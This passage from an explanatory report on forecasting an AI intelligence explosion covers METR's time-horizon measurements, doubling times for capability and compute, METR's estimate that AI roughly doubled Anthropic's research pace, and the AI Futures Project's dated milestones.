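Even someone who knew the right equation might not know the date of a singularity. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies *A* by the same factor, and a higher *A* tends to make the next idea come sooner. The waits between ideas shrink towards zero, which makes singular growth possible. It is certain to happen if λ/β is above 1 and never happens otherwise, so the randomness affects only the date.

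They used the values from Chan and colleagues' example and also asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Effect of each idea on *A* | Average date of infinity | 90% range | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | month 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | month 6.6 | 10.1 months |
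| 10% increase | month 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | month 11.4 | 5.6 months |
| doubling | month 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | month 17.3 | 1.7 months |
| tenfold increase | month 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | month 24.9 | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the date of the explosion is fairly predictable and observers get early warning. If it depends on a few big ideas, the explosion could come within seven months or take nearly five years, and an observer would typically recognise it about a week before the end. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because it isn't clear what should count as one idea.

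The detection times are also optimistic, because Li and colleagues assume an observer who sees every idea arrive and knows both the initial pace and how much each idea would speed up the next. Real observers see only papers, product releases and what companies choose to disclose. Li and colleagues present all of these figures as illustrations of the mathematics and warn against reading them as forecasts.

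Uncertainty about the returns themselves can make the average wait for an explosion infinite, even when only the cases where one happens are counted. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published 90% range for λ/β of about 0.73 to 2.09. In the cases where an explosion happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years. The average is infinite because returns only just above 1 make an explosion certain but extremely slow, and those cases pull the average up without limit. The median is therefore a much better summary of such a forecast.

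In the model, uncertainty about when the explosion will happen shrinks only as fast as the time left, which limits the benefit of waiting for a clearer picture. If each idea doubles *A*, there is a 90% chance that the remaining time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time, whether the explosion is years or days away. A government that needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to start by then.

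## Doubling times for AI capability and computing power

A warning based on doubling times is useful only if someone can measure how fast AI capability is doubling. The best-known attempt uses the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. They developed it at METR, which updates the figures as companies release new models.

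### Tasks, people and a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The last seven are research engineering problems rated at eight hours each. A computer can score every task.

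The researchers then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times. Each AI model tried each task about eight times.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

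probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *s* is how steeply the probability of success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is ½.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for calculating horizons at other success rates from the same curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, *s* is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon is about 35 seconds.

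METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not, as people often assume, how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

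### From seven months to under four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Across the leading models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the trend, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

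| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks made recent progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March, after publishing these figures, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

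Even the larger suite soon became too easy. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, but with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

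In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes forecasts made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the employee's forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

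Growth is super-exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling. A single speed-up around 2024 could also explain the fall from seven months to under four. METR has since estimated doubling times of 89 days in January and about 110 days in November. Because the tasks changed, the longer doubling time isn't evidence of a slowdown, but the estimates don't show further acceleration either. When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

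### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. They chose this length partly because new employees often become useful after about a month, once they have learned how the organisation works.

Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The table shows how long this takes at three months and at seven months per doubling, and gives the same figures for some nearer and more distant targets.

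| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 3 months each | At 7 months each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 21 months | 49 months | 28 months |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 37 months | 86 months | 49 months |

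Suppose the best model's horizon was exactly 16 hours in early May 2026. The horizon would reach one working month in March 2027 at the faster pace and April 2028 at the slower one. It would reach one working year in February 2028 or June 2030. Each extra doubling adds four months to the gap between the two dates, so two forecasters who roughly agree about next year can differ by years on when a distant milestone will arrive.

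An error in the starting level matters less, because it moves every date by the same amount, however distant the target. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates by about four months at the faster pace or eight at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

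In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. If the trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, AI had an even chance of reaching it by some point in 2027. They warned that the calculation leaves out most of the real uncertainty, including whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have used the same trend to predict dates for AI milestones.

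### Doubling times for computing power

Developers need computing power both to train AI models and to run them. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that total capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips sold so far, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

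Multiplying the usual doubling-time formula by 12 converts the first two growth factors in the table to doubling times in months. Conversely, a doubling time of 3.6 months means about 3.3 doublings a year, which is a yearly growth factor of 2^3.3, or roughly 10.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
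| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

This table does not show that AI capability is growing faster than computing power. The top two rows measure inputs, which developers can use in different ways. A company with twice as many chips might run twice as many copies of the same model, each with the same time horizon as before. If the company trains a larger model instead, the improvement depends on its methods and data as well as on the chips.

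Growth in chip sales slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, while the time horizon started growing faster. A delay could explain part of this difference, since a chip sold in 2023 might help train a model released in 2025. Computing power is still a constraint, and Kwa and colleagues expect that limits on it could slow the time horizon trend.

### The same progress on different scales

Comparing capability with computing power is also difficult because capability has no natural unit. Ord illustrates this with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Researchers often describe progress in computer chess as linear because the programs' ratings have risen by a roughly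 constant number of points a year, which means that their strength has grown roughly exponentially.

Imagine a program that gains 40 points a year on an opponent that never improves. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
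| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds double every three years, and the share of games won has almost stopped rising by year 20. All three columns are correct, so whether the program's progress is exponential depends on the scale. The same problem affects general indexes of AI capability, including the one from Anthropic that METR used to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

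Changing the scale can also create or remove super-exponential growth. For example, the logarithm of a quantity that grows double-exponentially grows exponentially. A mathematical singularity, where a quantity goes to infinity on some date, is harder to remove because the quantity's logarithm also goes to infinity on that date. The singularity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of games won.

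The time horizon has an advantage over an index because hours of human work mean something outside the test. But equal steps in hours may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty depends on the time it takes people. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely more difficult for AI. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

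This could explain part of the apparent acceleration. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, and February 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months.

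### A horizon that reaches infinity

Ord argues that a time horizon could become infinite while the AI system still lacked important abilities. He compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. On average it fails once in every 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks per failure is infinite. That average follows a hyperbola to a mathematical singularity, even though the success rate only rose steadily from 90% to 100%.

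Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The original mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at its event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only a result of their choice of coordinates.

In METR's formula, if *h* goes to infinity and *s* stays the same, the probability of success goes to 100% for tasks of every length, provided they are the kinds of tasks in the suite. A system at that limit might still be unable to learn continually from experience, learn from a few examples or be creative, because the suite doesn't test those abilities. Another system might also be far better at the same kinds of tasks, solving harder problems with much less computing power.

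An infinite time horizon therefore wouldn't imply infinite intelligence, or even human-level intelligence in every area. It also wouldn't mean that AI was improving itself infinitely fast. A time horizon measures the length of tasks rather than the speed of research, so Ord doubts that growing time horizons would make generation times shrink rapidly.

### How well the horizon matches real work

*How to game the METR plot* criticises the choice of tasks. In 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, but the suite contained only 14 tasks of that length. Their topics were public, so an AI company could raise its score, perhaps by accident, by training on similar problems. A commenter replied that the trend rests on six years of data and that other datasets also show exponential growth, which is good support for the trend but weak support for any single model's score.

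The human times are also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks, which matter most now. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR thinks correcting for errors in the times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

An error that affects short and long tasks differently would also change the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to a popular set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days. One likely reason is that the people who estimated the task lengths underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the horizons of weaker models too short and the trend too steep.

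Another objection is that 50% success is too unreliable for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR replies that the two grow at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original data, so the choice of threshold affects the horizon's length far more than its growth rate. To measure a 99% horizon accurately, METR would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

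Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to several other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. If such a trend continues with a doubling time of seven months, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is three to four years behind.

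METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. They also tested AI on real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make these changes than the people who maintained the code, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

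Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, work at OpenAI would be about five doublings behind the extrapolations, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the lag is increasing.

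Naam's evidence comes from the kind of work that matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it covers only a few months. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test, and it doesn't claim that its horizons apply directly to jobs.

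In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update tests some of those other abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results don't yet show how fast AI judgement is improving, because METR would need results from several generations of models to calculate a doubling time.

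## METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

A doubling time describes growth in one period. To measure whether growth has sped up, we can use a speed-up factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a reference period. With a factor of 2, developers make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two. The most thorough estimate of such a factor for an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

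### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

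Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

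Outsiders can therefore examine one argument, based on benchmark scores, and have to take METR's word for most of the rest.

### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. If you plot the scores of successive leading models against time, the slope of the line is the rate of progress in points per year. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

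The later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
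| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, there would be hardly any acceleration.

METR offered two explanations of the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 would overstate the change. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

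Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the Mythos model in April 2026, and then rose at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits well.

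A jump in progress could have a temporary cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that the model may have belonged to a new and larger class. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. But according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the same 80% figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when they shortened their forecasts five days later. It is the most important number in METR's assessment for predicting what happens next, but it has the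 least public support because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

### Tasks, research and capabilities

The speed of individual tasks, the output of research and the capabilities of AI models can each grow at a different rate. People often quote a figure for how much AI speeds up a task as if it were a speed-up in AI progress.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of the work was only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. AI may speed up the parts of a job that matter least, or help people do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

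The METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked through the next step for Anthropic, which had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the output of each researcher then rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

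Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If research output depends on labour to the power 0.55, as one estimate has it, the 2.8-fold gain in labour from eight times as much code speeds up research by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. Even this may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. If the code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise, and Kwa's more detailed model puts the gain per researcher at about 1.8 to 2.1 times.

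Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training as well as on research, so when research speeds up, progress in capabilities speeds up by less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this to work backwards from METR's result to the speed-up in research. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

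Suppose better algorithms used to account for half of progress and growing computing power for the other half. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, the boost from AI also has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Her final estimate is roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

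A factor of ten means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the reading, thinking and meetings. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this speedup "serial labor acceleration". When Anthropic staff reported a factor of four in the spring, it judged even that very unlikely.

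Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The factor of ten is also uncertain, because it is calculated from METR's uncertain estimate rather than measured. If AI has sped up capabilities progress by only 1.3 times, the same calculation gives a gain in labour of about two to two and a half times before the adjustment for harder ideas.

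### Anthropic's threshold

The speed-up factor also appears in a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of commitments for handling dangerous AI capabilities, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
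- The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic has moved steadily closer to saying that AI has doubled the speed of its research. In April it described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

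In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked.

METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked as if it "has already been crossed".

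The disagreement is partly about how to read the rule. METR uses the average rate of progress over nineteen months as its baseline, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best stretch before AI helped much was 15% faster than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 becomes 1.65. It also matters whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or only most of it, since METR guesses that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7. But Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and a company that says it may imminently meet a threshold seems close to expecting it.

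A more basic problem is that a threshold for AI's effect can miss acceleration from other sources. Kwa imagines that Anthropic's computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes each researcher 3.5 times as productive. By the earlier formula, research would run about five times as fast, but AI's contribution to the speed-up would only just have reached a factor of 2.

The history of these estimates also shows the value of outside review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR also complained that the company's argument overlooked how much partial automation could accelerate research, and partial automation was the main finding six months later.

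### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra's most striking claim is that a simple extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the passage. About a year's worth of AI progress took Anthropic from a modest acceleration to one where AI roughly doubles the pace. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months. If that doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on:

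6 + 3 + 1½ + ¾ + ... = 12 months

This is hyperbolic growth, with a mathematical singularity after a year, or after a little under nine months if the pace rises continuously instead of in steps. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and doesn't expect infinite progress.

Cotra acknowledges that the calculation takes METR's figure at face value and assumes smooth acceleration, meaning that each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress as the last. Nobody has observed this, because only one such doubling has happened. Whether the assumption holds depends on the returns to research effort, and Cotra's argument that ideas are getting harder to find is a reason to doubt it.

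The arithmetic also leaves out about three months of training time, which is already twice the length of the third step. The table shows when progress, starting from the doubled pace, would reach various multiples of its original pace if these assumptions changed.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | month 6 | month 9 | month 10.5 | month 12 |
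| The same, but no step shorter than three months | month 6 | month 9 | month 12 | never |
| 50% more each time | month 9 | month 16 | month 21 | month 36 |
| Twice as much each time | month 12 | month 24 | month 36 | never |

Two of the rows have no singularity, but progress keeps accelerating in every row. Even in the bottom row, after three years developers would be making sixteen years of progress per year.

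Two further assumptions are that the software doesn't reach a ceiling and that nobody slows down. Cotra thinks the ceiling is very far away. On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

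### If it was a single step

The same measurements could also reflect a one-time doubling in the speed of progress, which will now continue at the new pace. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued this after METR's assessment appeared, in a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Progress at the frontier of AI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and then stayed roughly steady at the new rate. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

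If so, each company has sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. This explains well how the acceleration began, and METR also believes that causes other than AI contributed at that point. It explains less well why progress is still fast a year later, which METR attributes mostly to AI. But since the reasons are redacted, nostalgebraist can't check them.

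Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, cites extrapolations in which even a one-off doubling of the rate of progress leads to AI that surpasses people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029. Linch sees no strong reason for the acceleration to stop at a factor of 2 and thinks factors of 4 and 8 could follow.

More index scores would distinguish the two possibilities, but not immediately. Suppose the original pace was 15 points a year and the current one is 30. If the pace stays at 30, Anthropic's best model gains 7.5 points in three months and 15 in six. In the continuous version of Cotra's extrapolation, it gains about 9 points in three months and 26 in six. The difference after three months is under two points, about as large as the gaps dprkay found between pairs of Anthropic models that were probably versions of the same one. After six months it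 is about eleven points, which would be hard to miss if the index still worked. It might not, since Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Data from other companies would also help. OpenAI had its jump in 2024, so on nostalgebraist's account it should not have another. If OpenAI's progress doubled in speed again as its staff came to rely on AI agents, a training method that arrived late couldn't be the reason.

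Repeated measurements of how much AI helps researchers would be the most direct evidence. Cotra's reasoning implies that this help has to keep growing even to hold progress at twice the old rate. If Anthropic's pace held steady while the help stayed the same, something other than AI would probably be sustaining that pace. If both kept rising together, without unusual growth in computing power, the case for compounding would be much stronger. Only Anthropic can now collect these measurements, and METR's access ended on 29 October.

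## The AI Futures Project's dated milestones

A speed-up factor measures how fast AI research is moving, but it doesn't give a date. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, specialises in dates. Its members name particular abilities that an AI system might have and estimate when the first system with each ability will exist, rather than forecasting a singularity.

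The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence, but the median forecasts were later, and many readers confused the two. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10% has 2027 as the most likely year but a median in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

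### Four milestones

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
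| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. |

The first two definitions describe a choice between two workforces. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody will see the milestone pass, but researchers can ask people what they would choose. According to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. At the SAR milestone, the company would rather lose all of its researchers than all of its AI. Repeating such questions every few months would be an easy way to track how close the milestone is.

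An SAR only has to be good at AI research and might be a poor lawyer or doctor, whereas TED-AI has to be good at everything people do with their minds. The group also describes TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Much of the disagreement about the group's forecasts is about how long AI would take to get from SAR to TED-AI.

Takeoff speed is then the time between two milestones, such as AC and TED-AI. This avoids the problem AI Impacts found in Bostrom's categories, which don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. In *AI 2027*, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

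The same approach lets the group check a scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence about 32 months later. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 49 months, arriving in mid-2029, and the one-year takeoff would last about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the pace to about 75% in July. These calculations assume a constant pace, but they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

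### From effective compute to a date

The group's forecasts rely on the AI Futures Model, which it published at the end of 2025. The model represents progress as growth in effective compute and converts this into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026, the model estimated that the best AI scored 161 points and was gaining 15 points a year.

Effective compute grows with more chips and better software. At each level of effective compute, the model estimates how much of the coding AI can do and how much this speeds up programmers. Faster coding speeds up research, which improves the software and lets AI do more of the coding. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone arrives when effective compute is high enough for AI to do all coding work by itself.

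Beyond AC, the model relies on a measure of "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland assumes that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. As AI systems' taste improves, they make more progress with the same computing power, until a company no longer needs human researchers.

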